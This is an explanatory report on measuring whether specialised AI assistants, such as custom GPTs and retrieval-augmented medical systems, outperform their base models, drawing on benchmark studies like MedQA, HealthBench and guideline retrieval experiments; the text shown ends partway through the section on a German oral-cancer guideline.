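# Do specialised AI assistants outperform the general models they are built on, and how can the difference be measured?

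## What a specialised assistant adds to a general model

A specialised AI assistant is a product for one field, such as medicine, law or programming. Most of these products run on a general language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text how to continue a prompt and can answer questions on almost any subject. The maker adds components such as a set of instructions, a library of documents for the model to search, a calculator, or a program that calls the model several times and combines the results. A hospital deciding whether to pay for the product and a researcher studying whether the method works both need to know whether the assistant answers better than the general model alone. If it does, they will also want to know whether the gain is large, unlikely to be due to chance, and likely to remain when the next general model is released.

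The *base model* is the general model tested without the specialised addition. An *overlay* is anything the maker adds around the base model without changing its weights. The weights are the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model turns a prompt into an answer.

### A custom GPT, part by part

OpenAI's custom GPTs are a good example because the form for building one has a separate field for each part of the assistant. OpenAI's help page *GPTs in ChatGPT* defines them as versions of ChatGPT "configured for a specific purpose". A hospital pharmacist, for example, could build one to answer questions about drug doses without writing any code.

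She would have started with the instructions, which ChatGPT applies to every conversation with that GPT and which set its task, its tone and what it should avoid. Hers might tell the model to ask about the patient's kidney function before it suggests a dose. Instructions usually add little knowledge. They steer behaviour the model was already capable of, and anybody could type the same sentence into plain ChatGPT. But they still matter, and OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* advises builders to tighten the instructions and add examples before they add more tools, since this often fixes a problem faster.

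A builder can also upload up to 20 files of up to 512 MB each, which is far more text than a model can read along with one question. The system therefore searches the files and gives the model only the passages that look relevant, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). OpenAI's *Builder Bootcamp* (2026), a session for developers, covers the usual steps of structuring the source documents, loading them into a vector store, retrieving the relevant passages, and generating an answer from them. A vector store holds a list of numbers representing each passage's meaning. Passages on similar subjects get similar numbers, so a search for "renal impairment" can find a paragraph about failing kidneys.

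OpenAI keeps some details of how a custom GPT does this secret. According to a reply in *Understanding the Algorithm Behind ChatGPT's Custom GPTs and Improving RAG Accuracy*, a thread on the company's developer forum, the model has a search tool, writes its own query and gets back ranked chunks of the files. The user who opened the thread had put the same PDFs into a custom GPT and a home-made retrieval system, and found the home-made one far less accurate. This is one person's impression, without figures, but it suggests caution about any result labelled only "with retrieval", since two systems can search the same documents and perform very differently.

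Actions connect the GPT to outside programs through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The model writes a request, the outside program processes it, and the model uses the result in its answer. The pharmacist could connect a stock database or a dosing calculator this way. A calculator is a *symbolic tool*, a program that follows exact rules. Code interpreters, logic solvers and proof checkers are also symbolic tools. Web search and a code interpreter are built in, so the builder only has to switch them on.

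The form does not fix the base model a custom GPT uses. A builder can recommend one, but a user with access to several can switch, and when OpenAI retires a model, the GPT moves automatically to a similar current one. After OpenAI removed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, a GPT could answer differently even if its instructions and files had not changed. A test result for a custom GPT therefore means little unless it identifies the model used.

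Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, which its author checked against the vendors' own pages on 4 December 2026, reports that custom GPTs will stop running on 11 December, with deferrals into February 2027 for some organisations. Google will replace its equivalent, Gems, with "skills" in March 2027 at the earliest. OpenAI is replacing custom GPTs with plugins. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a plugin can combine skills, which are reusable instructions, with connected apps, and builders may be able to carry over a GPT's instructions and knowledge. Users had to open a custom GPT or call it up by name, but ChatGPT uses an installed plugin automatically when it is relevant to the request. This affects measurement because an ordinary ChatGPT session may use plugins that the user has forgotten about.

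### Orchestration and fine-tuning

If the forum account is right, the model in a custom GPT decides when to search. In *orchestration*, a fixed program directs the work by calling one or more models several times and combining their outputs. One call might propose diagnoses, another look for objections, and a last one pick the answer. *MedMASLab* (2026) provides a common framework for testing medical systems in which several models work together. Orchestration can change an answer without new information. It gives the model more attempts, which makes its benefit hard to measure because the base model could have been given more attempts too.

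Fine-tuning, unlike an overlay, produces a new model. The maker trains the base model further on examples from the field, which changes its weights. An overlay can be turned off with a setting and reused on next year's base model, but a maker who fine-tunes must repeat the training to move to another base. To measure what fine-tuning achieved, a tester needs a copy of the model as it was before the training.

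Some systems combine extra training with added software. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, trained models on 715 gigabytes of code from the code-sharing site GitHub and found that, with this training alone, the models solved very few programming contest problems. They then fine-tuned the models on such problems and added a program that drew huge numbers of candidate solutions and filtered them. AlphaCode's final score reflects all of these parts, so measuring how much each contributed requires removing parts and testing again.

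### What the common tests contain

MedQA is a long-used benchmark in medicine. Jin, Pan and colleagues collected its questions from real and mock medical board exams for *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020). The English part has 12,723 four-option multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The test set contains 1,273 of these, so one percentage point of accuracy is about 13 questions. In a typical question, a 27-year-old man has pain on urination, white cells in his urine and a negative culture, and reports unprotected sex on a recent trip. The correct answer for the most likely cause is *Chlamydia trachomatis*.

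MedQA began as a test of retrieval. Jin and colleagues supplied 18 textbooks for systems to search, and two medical experts who checked a sample of the US questions found that the books held enough evidence to answer 88% of the sample. The best system of 2020 scored 36.7%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The format is limited because the exam writer has already chosen which facts about the patient to supply and which four answers to consider. The questions were also freely available online before Jin and colleagues gathered them, so a later model may have trained on them. The presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data is called *contamination*.

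HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, has models write open-ended replies instead of choosing from a list of answers. It consists of 5,000 conversations about health, some with lay people and some with professionals, and the model being tested writes the next reply in each. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped to develop it. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing criteria worth between −10 and +10 points each, and a second model judges whether the reply meets each criterion. The reply's score is the points it earned divided by the sum of the positive points available.

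*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from HealthBench's Hard subset, 1,000 conversations on which models do especially badly. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia has had a big joint bleed and their blood pressure is still dropping despite treatment. The reply earns 7 points for mentioning fluid resuscitation. It never tells the clinician to call for emergency help, so it misses out on 10 points and incurs a 10-point penalty. It also misses out on 8 points because it gives no specific dose of clotting factor. The total is −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12.

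Accounts differ on how to treat that negative score. Ravichandran and colleagues describe a rule that raises it to zero immediately. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which follows the official protocol, averages over all the conversations first and then limits the result to between 0 and 1, so the −0.12 lowers the average. The order matters on the Hard subset, where scores near zero are common, because clipping each reply's score separately can only give the same result or a higher one.

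AlphaCode is a programming system, and CodeContests is the benchmark that Li and colleagues released with it. The benchmark can also be used to test other models. It has 13,328 problems for training, 117 for validation and 165 for testing, so five test problems make a difference of three percentage points. A program counts as correct if it passes all of a problem's tests, including those hidden from the system. When Li and colleagues checked a sample of solutions that had passed the original tests, 62% were wrong. They generated many more tests and dropped problems with poor test coverage, which cut the figure to 4%.

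All of AlphaCode's training data appeared on or before 14 July 2021, and the test problems came out after 21 September of that year, which protected its result from contamination. The dates don't protect a test of a 2026 model, whose training data may well include those problems and their published solutions.

### Matched and product comparisons

A *matched comparison* runs the same base model on the same questions with and without the overlay, keeping everything else equal, so any difference beyond chance is due to the overlay. A *product comparison* compares a finished assistant with a different model or product, so its result mixes the effects of the overlay and the base model.

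Ravichandran and colleagues compared DR. INFO, a clinical assistant that relies on retrieval, with general models, in a study funded by its maker, Synduct. On HealthBench Hard, DR. INFO scored 0.68, against a published 0.46 for GPT-5, a general model that OpenAI released in 2025. That gap might be all that matters to a buyer choosing between the two, but it does not show how much the retrieval contributed, because the paper neither names the model inside DR. INFO nor tests that model alone. The general models in the same comparison ranged from 0.02 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.46 for GPT-5. Choosing a different base model can therefore change the score by 0.44, twice the gap between GPT-5 and DR. INFO.

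Another problem with the 0.46 is that it comes from OpenAI's published results, and so presumably from a different *harness*, the software through which a model sees a test, uses tools and submits its answers. If Synduct's team clipped each reply's score at zero, as their account describes, and OpenAI clipped only the average, then part of the gap comes from how the scores were calculated.

The same paper grades DR. INFO and two rival assistants, OpenEvidence and Pathway, with the same procedure on 100 conversations. DR. INFO scored 0.72 and the others 0.49 and 0.48. The 95% confidence interval for its lead over OpenEvidence runs from 0.18 to 0.28, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were sampled. The products may score differently because they search different documents, run on different models, or have instructions that suit the rubric to different degrees. Only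 a matched comparison could separate these explanations.

The comparison still depends on which tools are switched off in the base model. Frontier models in 2026 usually come with web search and code execution, so "base" can mean either the bare model, answering from its weights alone, or the general product, with the tools its ordinary users get. If an assistant searches the medical literature, a comparison with the bare model measures everything that searching achieves, while a comparison with the general product measures only how much better the assistant searches than the existing tool. A researcher who studies retrieval needs the first comparison, but a hospital that already pays for a general subscription should use the second. The general product also changes over time. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) announced the end of new custom GPTs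 for affected enterprise customers and the arrival of another general model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

### The arithmetic of fixes and breaks

An overlay can do harm as well as good. A retrieved passage may supply a fact that the model lacked, or it may pull the model away from an answer that it had right. Let *a* be the accuracy of the base model, the share of questions it gets right. The *fix rate*, *f*, is the share of its wrong answers that the overlay turns into right ones. The *break rate*, *h*, is the share of its right answers that the overlay turns into wrong ones. Accuracy with the overlay is then *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*f*, and subtracting *a* leaves

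gain = (1 − *a*)*f* − *ah*

Take an overlay that fixes a fifth of the wrong answers and breaks one right answer in 25, so that *f* = 0.20 and *h* = 0.04. For every 1,000 questions:

| Base accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 126 | 15 | +11.1 |
| 0.70 | 60 | 28 | +3.2 |
| 0.83 | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 38 | −2.8 |

The base accuracy in the top row is roughly that of the best MedQA system in 2020, and at that level this overlay would look like a large improvement. At a base accuracy of 0.95, the same overlay makes the assistant worse than its base model, even though its fix rate is still five times its break rate, because a strong model makes few errors to fix and gives many right answers that the overlay could break. The gain falls to zero at *a* = *f*/(*f* + *h*), which here is 0.20/0.24, or 0.83.

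The table uses fixed values for both rates for illustration, but in practice they can change with the base model. The questions that a strong model still gets wrong are probably harder, which would lower *f*, but a strong model may also be better at ignoring a useless passage, which would lower *h*. Results on an old model therefore can't be used to predict results on a new one.

The net gain also doesn't show the rates at which an overlay fixes and breaks answers. At a base accuracy of 0.70, an overlay that fixed 32 answers in 1,000 and broke none would show the same +3.2 points as the one in the table, which breaks 28. A hospital is unlikely to treat the two as equal. To tell them apart, a tester has to keep the result for each question with and without the overlay, not just the two totals. HealthBench gives replies partial scores instead of marking them right or wrong, but each of its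 criteria is either met or unmet, so a tester can count how many criteria the overlay fixes and breaks.

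## How retrieval changes an answer, and where it fails

Retrieval takes several steps to get from a library of documents to a finished answer, and a fault in any of them can make the answer worse instead of better. The experiments described here use the bare model, without web search, as the base for comparison.

### From question to cited answer

*From Retrieval to Generation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives this exam question as an example. A 20-year-old man has hearing loss in both ears and tingling in his face. A genetic test finds a mutation in NF2, a gene on chromosome 22 that encodes a protein called merlin. Which of these is he at increased risk of: renal cell carcinoma, meningioma, astrocytoma or vascular malformations? The answer is meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain.

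Before anyone asks a question, the system's builder splits the documents into passages, or chunks, and indexes them. *RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) used chunks of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), each sharing 100 tokens with the next so that a sentence at the boundary kept some of its context. Splitting can still separate facts that belong together. For the man with NF2, one retrieved passage explains the mutation and the role of merlin but does not name the diseases that result, while another lists meningiomas among the risks.

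The system then needs a query. The simplest choice is the question as written, but exam questions come with answer options, and researchers differ on whether to include them. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) leaves the options out of the search because real medical questions come without them. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) includes them. For the man with NF2, this would add "meningioma" to the query, along with three wrong answers.

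Next, the system ranks the passages. BM25, the standard keyword method, adds up a score for every query word that a passage contains:

score for one word = rarity × *n*(*k*₁ + 1) / (*n* + *k*₁(1 − *b* + *b* × *L*/*M*))

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, *L* is the passage's length and *M* is the average passage length. Rarity is a weight that is higher for words found in fewer passages, so "merlin" counts for far more than "risk". Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, set *k*₁ to 0.9 and *b* to 0.4. With these settings, in a passage of average length, one occurrence scores 1 times the rarity weight, two score 1.31 times and ten score 1.74 times, so repeating a word adds little. The *b* term lowers the scores of long passages, which are more likely to contain the word by chance.

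BM25 scores only shared words, so it can miss a passage that makes the same point in different words. Ranking by embeddings, the lists of numbers that a vector store holds, can find such a passage, but it can also select one that is on the same subject as the question and lacks the fact the answer needs. MedCPT, an embedding model that several of these studies use, was trained on search logs from PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts.

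Many systems combine the two rankings by reciprocal rank fusion. A passage at rank *r* on a list gets 1/(60 + *r*) points, and the system adds its points from both lists. A passage ranked fifth on both lists gets 0.031, more than the 0.029 for a passage ranked first on one and twentieth on the other.

The system puts the top *k* passages into the prompt along with the question. Buskila used 3 passages, Nourbakhsh and colleagues 5, and Xiong and colleagues 32. A larger *k* makes the prompt more likely to contain the needed fact, but also adds more irrelevant text. When Xiong and colleagues varied *k* with GPT-3.5, accuracy on exam questions rose until *k* reached about 32, and with 8 or fewer passages, retrieval could give lower accuracy than no retrieval. The model did worst when the relevant passage was in the middle of the prompt.

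Finally, the model writes its answer and, if instructed, its references. It generates references in the same way as any other text, so they may cite a passage it didn't rely on, or even a source that doesn't exist.

### Eighteen experts trace the evidence

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had people check these steps one at a time. They took 100 questions that patients had asked doctors online and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and listed the facts that an adequate answer to each must contain, 1,924 in all. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered every question with and without retrieval, giving 800 answers. The retrieval system, a typical one, used the question as the query, ranked passages from PubMed abstracts, textbooks, clinical guidelines, Wikipedia and StatPearls (a clinical reference work) with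 MedCPT, and passed on the top 16.

Nine medical students compared the passages and references with the required facts. Nine residents and clinical fellows judged the answers without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval. Together, the two groups made 80,482 annotations.

Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, meaning that they supported at least part of a required fact. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 was relevant. On average, the passages for a question together covered 40.7% of the required facts. Searches did worse on exam questions (15.5% of passages were relevant) than on patients' questions (28.1%), probably because an exam case describes findings and leaves the reader to work out the disease, while the useful passages are about the disease.

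The models also chose poorly from the retrieved passages. About 41.3% of the passages GPT-4o cited were relevant, and it left about half of the relevant ones uncited. Llama-3.1-8B left nearly three-quarters of the relevant passages uncited. About a third of its references matched no retrieved passage, and when the team looked up a sample of these, they could not confirm the existence of 77.2%.

The share of GPT-4o's answers without a single false statement fell from 68% without retrieval to 62% with it, while the share of individual statements that were true fell by only 1.6 points. The first drop is only 12 answers in 200, and annotators agreed only moderately about what was factual (0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so it is better evidence that retrieval failed to help than that it did harm. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers without a false statement hardly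 changed with retrieval, from 39.5% to 38.5%, but the share of required facts that its answers covered fell by 5.3 points.

Those omissions depended on what the search found. When it found no support for a required fact, Llama-3.1-8B's coverage of such facts fell from 46.7% without retrieval to 39.4% with it. When the search found support and the model cited it, coverage rose from 51.9% to 57.1%. GPT-4o showed the same pattern with smaller changes. Part of the rise may come from counting only cases where the model cited the support, since a model is more likely to cite a source for a fact it mentions.

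Models can use retrieved passages that don't answer the question. GPT-4o wrote that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen, but the study it cited had used that dose to measure how the body absorbs and clears the drug and did not address which dose was safe. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama-3.1-8B included some of that material in its reply.

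### Two repairs, and what they gained

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix the search and the selection. In their first change, query reformulation, the model answers without retrieval, and its reasoning and answer become the search query. The query for an exam case then contains a suspected disease as well as a list of findings. But a wrong suspicion misdirects the search. In one child's case, the model suspected parvovirus B19, so the search concentrated on parvovirus and missed the evidence for the correct diagnosis, a bacterial infection called ehrlichiosis.

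Their other change was an evidence filter, a second model that reads the top 256 passages and decides whether each one supports an answer. Kim and colleagues made the filter by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 3,200 question-passage pairs labelled by the experts. The answering model receives only the passages the filter accepts, and if there are none, it answers without any. The filter still makes many mistakes. Its F1 score, which combines the share of accepted passages that are relevant with the share of relevant passages that are accepted, was 0.62 out of 1. GPT-4o scored 0.44 on the same task without special training.

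The team tested both versions of the pipeline on 2,374 new questions from five medical benchmarks, including MedQA, this time with up to 32 retrieved passages. The table shows the percentage-point change relative to the same model without retrieval, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Accuracy without retrieval | Change with conventional retrieval | Change with both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
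| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | +2.1 (0.0 to 4.1) | +6.6 (4.6 to 8.6) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | +0.7 (−1.0 to 2.3) | +2.6 (1.0 to 4.2) |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | +0.2 (−1.1 to 1.4) | +0.5 (−0.8 to 1.9) |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | −2.6 (−3.9 to −1.3) | −1.0 (−2.3 to 0.3) |

With both repairs, retrieval helped the two Llama models by more than chance would explain. For GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the intervals in the last column include zero, so the data do not show whether it helped or hurt. Conventional retrieval clearly made GPT-5.4 worse. Five more models roughly fit the trend of smaller gains at higher base scores. For example, with both repairs, gpt-oss-20b gained 3.1 points from a base of 70.2%, while Qwen3.5-27B lost 1.0 point from a base of 78.2%. The repaired pipeline beat the conventional one for all nine models, but it did not always beat no retrieval.

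The results were similar on 1,278 JAMA Clinical Challenges, difficult published cases with four options each. With both repairs, Llama-3.1-8B gained 5.0 points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.9), Llama-3.1-70B gained 3.5 (0.8 to 6.3) and GPT-4o gained 2.0 (0.1 to 3.9). GPT-5.4, which got 85.4% right on its own, lost 1.0 point with both repairs and 5.0 points with conventional retrieval.

The fix-and-break formula may explain why the gains shrink. To break even on the benchmark questions, retrieval needs a fix rate 1.2 times its break rate with Llama-3.1-8B, but 4.7 times with GPT-5.4. A pipeline whose fix rate was twice its break rate would therefore raise Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy but lower GPT-5.4's.

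The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the repaired pipeline calls the answering model twice and the filter up to 256 times, while the base model gets a single attempt. Some of the small models' gain might be achievable with fewer calls. The models may also have seen the public questions in training, which could raise the base scores and hide a benefit from retrieval. Kim and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised questions, and removing the few suspect ones barely changed the results.

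Another test used 2,019 non-public dermatology consultations from Yale's hospitals. The share of cases in which Llama-3.1-8B's first-choice diagnosis matched the documented one rose by 8.2 percentage points with conventional retrieval and by 10.5 with repaired retrieval. For Llama-3.1-70B, the repairs added 5.3 points. The hospital's privacy rules excluded GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so the test doesn't show whether a strong model would have improved. In a blinded review of 40 of these cases, Llama-3.1-8B missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in 6, whether it had no retrieval, conventional retrieval or repaired retrieval.

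### Distraction by irrelevant passages

If most retrieved text is irrelevant, how much does the irrelevant part hurt? Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested this on PubMedQA, a set of research questions with the answers yes, no or maybe. They picked 100 questions for which every search method had, in the opinion of a judging model, found enough information to answer. They then repeated the test with 20 unrelated documents mixed in. These are the results for BM25:

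| Model | No retrieval | Sufficient passages | Same, plus 20 unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 58% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41% | 66% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 51% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38% | 35% | 25% |

With only 100 questions, differences of a few points mean little, but every model scored lower with the unrelated documents than without retrieval, and Llama-3.1-70B lost 40 points. If the team retrieved their usual five documents, at most a fifth of the text in the last column was useful, close to the 21.8% that Kim's experts found in an ordinary search. But an ordinary search returns passages on roughly the right subject, so these unrelated documents may be an unusually severe test.

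Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the models' weak use of evidence, more than the quality of the search. The two Qwen models fit that conclusion, since they gained nothing even from sufficient passages. Llama-3.1-70B fits it less well. It gained 25 points when the passages were good, so a better search would help it a lot.

This test was a side experiment in a much larger study, published in June 2026, of the same five open models, ten sets of medical questions, four search methods and four document collections. Gains from retrieval were typically within 1–2 points. The team scored open-ended answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, from 0 to 100. The largest average gain for any model on this score was 1.18 points. Because ROUGE-L compares wording, it can miss a medical improvement, so these results are weak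 evidence on their own.

The multiple-choice results are easier to interpret and less favourable to retrieval. Across three exam sets, Mistral-7B averaged 75.7% without retrieval and between 68.6% and 72.3% with it, depending on the document collection. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82.8% to between 77.3% and 80.9%. With retrieval, Llama-3.1-70B ranged from 0.5 points above its unaided score to 4.1 points below, a wider spread than the paper's summary suggests. It did worst with HealthCareMagic, a collection of patients' online questions to doctors and the replies.

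### Counting fixes and breaks

Unlike most of these studies, Buskila's reports how many answers retrieval changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. It tested Gemma 3, a general model, and MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 with further medical training. Each has 4 billion parameters (weights), which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Both models answered all 1,273 MedQA test questions without retrieval and with up to three passages retrieved from a collection of exam explanations.

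Medical training added 6.8 points, taking accuracy from 46.4% to 53.3%, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Retrieval added nothing statistically significant to either model. The fix and break rates below follow from Buskila's counts:

| Base model | Accuracy alone | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% | 156 of 682 (22.9%) | 145 of 591 (24.5%) | +0.9 points |
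| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 124 of 595 (20.8%) | 148 of 678 (21.8%) | −1.9 points |

Retrieval changed more than a fifth of all the answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Few of these changes can be random, because each model gave almost the same answers when Buskila repeated the questions. At the observed rates of correcting wrong answers and spoiling right ones, retrieval would leave accuracy unchanged if the model's accuracy without it were about 48% for Gemma or 49% for MedGemma. Gemma started just below that level and gained slightly, while MedGemma started above it and became less accurate.

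The test cannot rule out a modest benefit, since a rough 95% interval for Gemma's gain, calculated from the counts, runs from −1.8 to +3.5 points. Buskila also tried only one document collection and one embedding model, and the choice of collection and search method can matter a lot. Still, the result is a reason for anyone building on a model of this size to try a medically trained base before spending money on a retrieval system.

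### Where retrieval gained most

The best-known result in favour of medical retrieval dates from 2024. Xiong and colleagues built MIRAGE, a benchmark of 7,663 questions from five existing sets, and MedRAG, a toolkit for testing different searches and models on it. They reported that retrieval improved accuracy by up to 18%. That figure is relative. GPT-3.5 rose from 60.7% to 71.6%, which is 10.9 percentage points. In both the plain and the retrieval runs, the prompt told the model to reason step by step. The gains were very uneven across the five sets:

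| Question set | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with retrieval | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med (exams) | 72.9% | 75.5% | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| MedQA (exams) | 65.0% | 66.6% | 84.0% | 82.8% |
| MedMCQA (exams) | 55.3% | 58.0% | 69.9% | 66.7% |
| PubMedQA (research) | 36.0% | 67.4% | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| BioASQ (research) | 74.3% | 90.3% | 84.3% | 92.6% |

PubMedQA and BioASQ account for 87% of GPT-3.5's average gain from retrieval, while GPT-4 did worse with retrieval on all three exam sets. Retrieval helped on PubMedQA because its questions are based on PubMed abstracts. Xiong and colleagues removed the abstract from each question but kept PubMed in the document collection, and the search ranked the right abstract first 79.6% of the time. Without the abstract, GPT-3.5 scored close to the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

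This benefit matters to someone who wants the finding of a particular published study, but it is little evidence that retrieval improves diagnosis. It also depends on which collection the model searches. When GPT-3.5 searched only textbooks, its PubMedQA accuracy fell to about 30%, below its score without retrieval.

Sivakumar and colleagues found similarly large gains on 59 questions about US preventive care guidelines, which were included in the collection. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 35% to 71%, and gemma-2-9b's from 33% to 69%. Giving these models the whole document instead of selected passages raised their accuracy only to 54% and 61%, so selecting passages helped more than supplying the full text. Qwen2.5-7B gained only 4 points, or about two questions. Accuracy can also overstate how well retrieval works. Sivakumar and colleagues classed 33.9% of their best pipeline's responses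 as lucky guesses, meaning that the answer was correct but the search had not found the supporting text.

They also cite a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. It found that retrieval multiplied the base models' odds of a right answer on clinical tasks by 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). These odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. An odds ratio of 1.35 would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 57%, or from 90% to 92.4%.

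The pooled figure is good evidence that retrieval helped on average with the models and tasks in those studies, but it is a poor guide to how retrieval will affect a new model. An odds ratio above 1 predicts a gain whatever the model's accuracy without retrieval, so applying it to GPT-5.4 would predict an improvement where Kim and colleagues measured a loss.

A newer benchmark, MRAG-Bench, poses the more serious challenge to the negative results. Li and Zhu (2026), in *MRAG*, tested eight models on the same five kinds of multiple-choice question as MIRAGE and found that all eight averaged higher with retrieval. GPT-4o rose from 80.2% to 85.2%. Much of that gain again came from PubMedQA, where it improved by 21.1 points, and it slipped slightly on MMLU-Med and MedMCQA. But it also rose from 86.5% to 89.3% on MedQA, and the strange construction of PubMedQA cannot explain a gain on exam questions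 where the model was already strong.

Li and Zhu searched with a general embedding model and passed eight passages to the answering model. Their prompt, used both with and without retrieval, had the model draft an answer and then revise it. Revision may let a model notice irrelevant passages, which would lower the break rate, but nobody has tested this directly. When GPT-4 judged longer written answers, retrieval raised GPT-4o's usefulness rating and lowered its readability rating. The paper's text also reports an improvement in knowledge, but its table shows the knowledge rating falling.

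### Why the studies disagree

The document collection explains the largest gaps. When it contains the source of the question, retrieval can correct many wrong answers, and the gain is large even for GPT-4o. Exam questions usually require connecting several facts through reasoning, so a single passage is unlikely to supply the answer.

The gain from retrieval also depends on the strength of the base model, but studies disagree on the direction. Kim and colleagues found smaller gains for stronger models. Li and Zhu compared six sizes of Qwen2.5 on PubMedQA and MedQA and found that the gain grew slightly with size. Both can be true, because a larger model has fewer errors to correct but may make better use of a good passage. Even the largest Qwen2.5 scored only 55.6% on MedQA without retrieval in their test, so it had far more errors to correct than GPT-5.4.

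That 55.6% points to another cause, the prompt and the rest of the harness. Nourbakhsh and colleagues report 81.9% for Qwen2.5-72B on the same test, also without retrieval. For Llama-3.1-8B they report 83.8%, while Kim and colleagues measured 67.2% on a sample of the same questions. Differences in prompts, settings or how the software extracts answers could explain the gaps, and the 72-billion-parameter models may not have been the same release. The higher figures are more surprising, because they would put Llama-3.1-8B above the 79.6% that Kim and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-70B. These gaps of 26 and 17 points are far larger than most of the effects the studies set out to measure. A poor prompt makes the base model look weak and leaves more errors for retrieval to fix, some of which a better prompt would have fixed without retrieval.

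Some systems also use a stronger model to help the one that answers. Li and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's MedQA score from 62.4% to 75.6% with a system that combines retrieved passages with passages written by a model. The score was 63.5% without the written passages and 72.9% without the retrieved ones. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the passages, and GPT-4o-mini summarised the material, looked for gaps and selected what the answering model would see. Retrieval contributed a little, but most of the gain came from what the other models wrote and selected. A fair baseline would include GPT-4o-mini answering alone.

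The studies disagree partly because they were done at different times and so tested different base models. The 18% figure is for GPT-3.5. The strongest model in any of these tests, GPT-5.4, predates the GPT-6 models, whose results could support either side. The benchmarks mostly test established medical knowledge, which a strong model is likely to have learned. As Kim and colleagues point out, the benchmarks rarely cover new guidelines, a hospital's own protocols or a patient's records, where even the best model may lack a fact that a document could supply.

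## Retrieving what the model cannot know: recent, private and legal sources

Retrieval ought to help more with questions that depend on a particular document than with textbook medicine. The model may not have been trained on the document, as with a patient's discharge summary, or may be unable to reproduce it exactly, as with a 156-page guideline that grades each of its recommendations. A lawyer also needs the answer to cite a real case and describe the ruling correctly.

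### One guideline and five base models

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, ran a matched comparison on the German guideline for cancer of the mouth. They wrote 50 questions whose answers are in the guideline. 22 were factual, 17 were about the strength of a recommendation or its evidence, and the rest were clinical decisions and cases. Five base models without web search answered the questions both unaided and with the five guideline passages ranked highest by a search.

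Claude Sonnet 5, whose developer had no model in the test, graded each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 against a reference answer. It was not told which answers had used retrieval. It also flagged hallucinations, defined as invented details or claims that contradict the reference answer or established knowledge.

| Base model | Change in accuracy score with retrieval (95% confidence interval) | Answers with a hallucination, unaided | Answers with a hallucination, with retrieval |
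|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | +0.94 (0.58 to 1.30) | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | +0.86 (0.50 to 1.22) | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.72 (0.36 to 1.08) | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.36 (−0.01 to 0.72) | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | +0.30 (−0.07 to 0.66) | 28% | 4% |

GPT-5 scored 4.48 with retrieval, which implies a score of about 4.18 without it, so it had little room to improve. Chance could explain its gain in accuracy but is much less likely to explain the fall in hallucinations. The two measures can change by different amounts because an otherwise correct answer with one invented detail may still earn a 4 but counts fully as a hallucination.

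Part of the fall in hallucinations may be due to the prompt, which asked every model for recommendation grades where possible. A model without the guideline could only supply a grade from memory. Retrieval also cut the average answer from 484 words to 264, which left fewer claims to get wrong, but the fall remained after a statistical adjustment for length.

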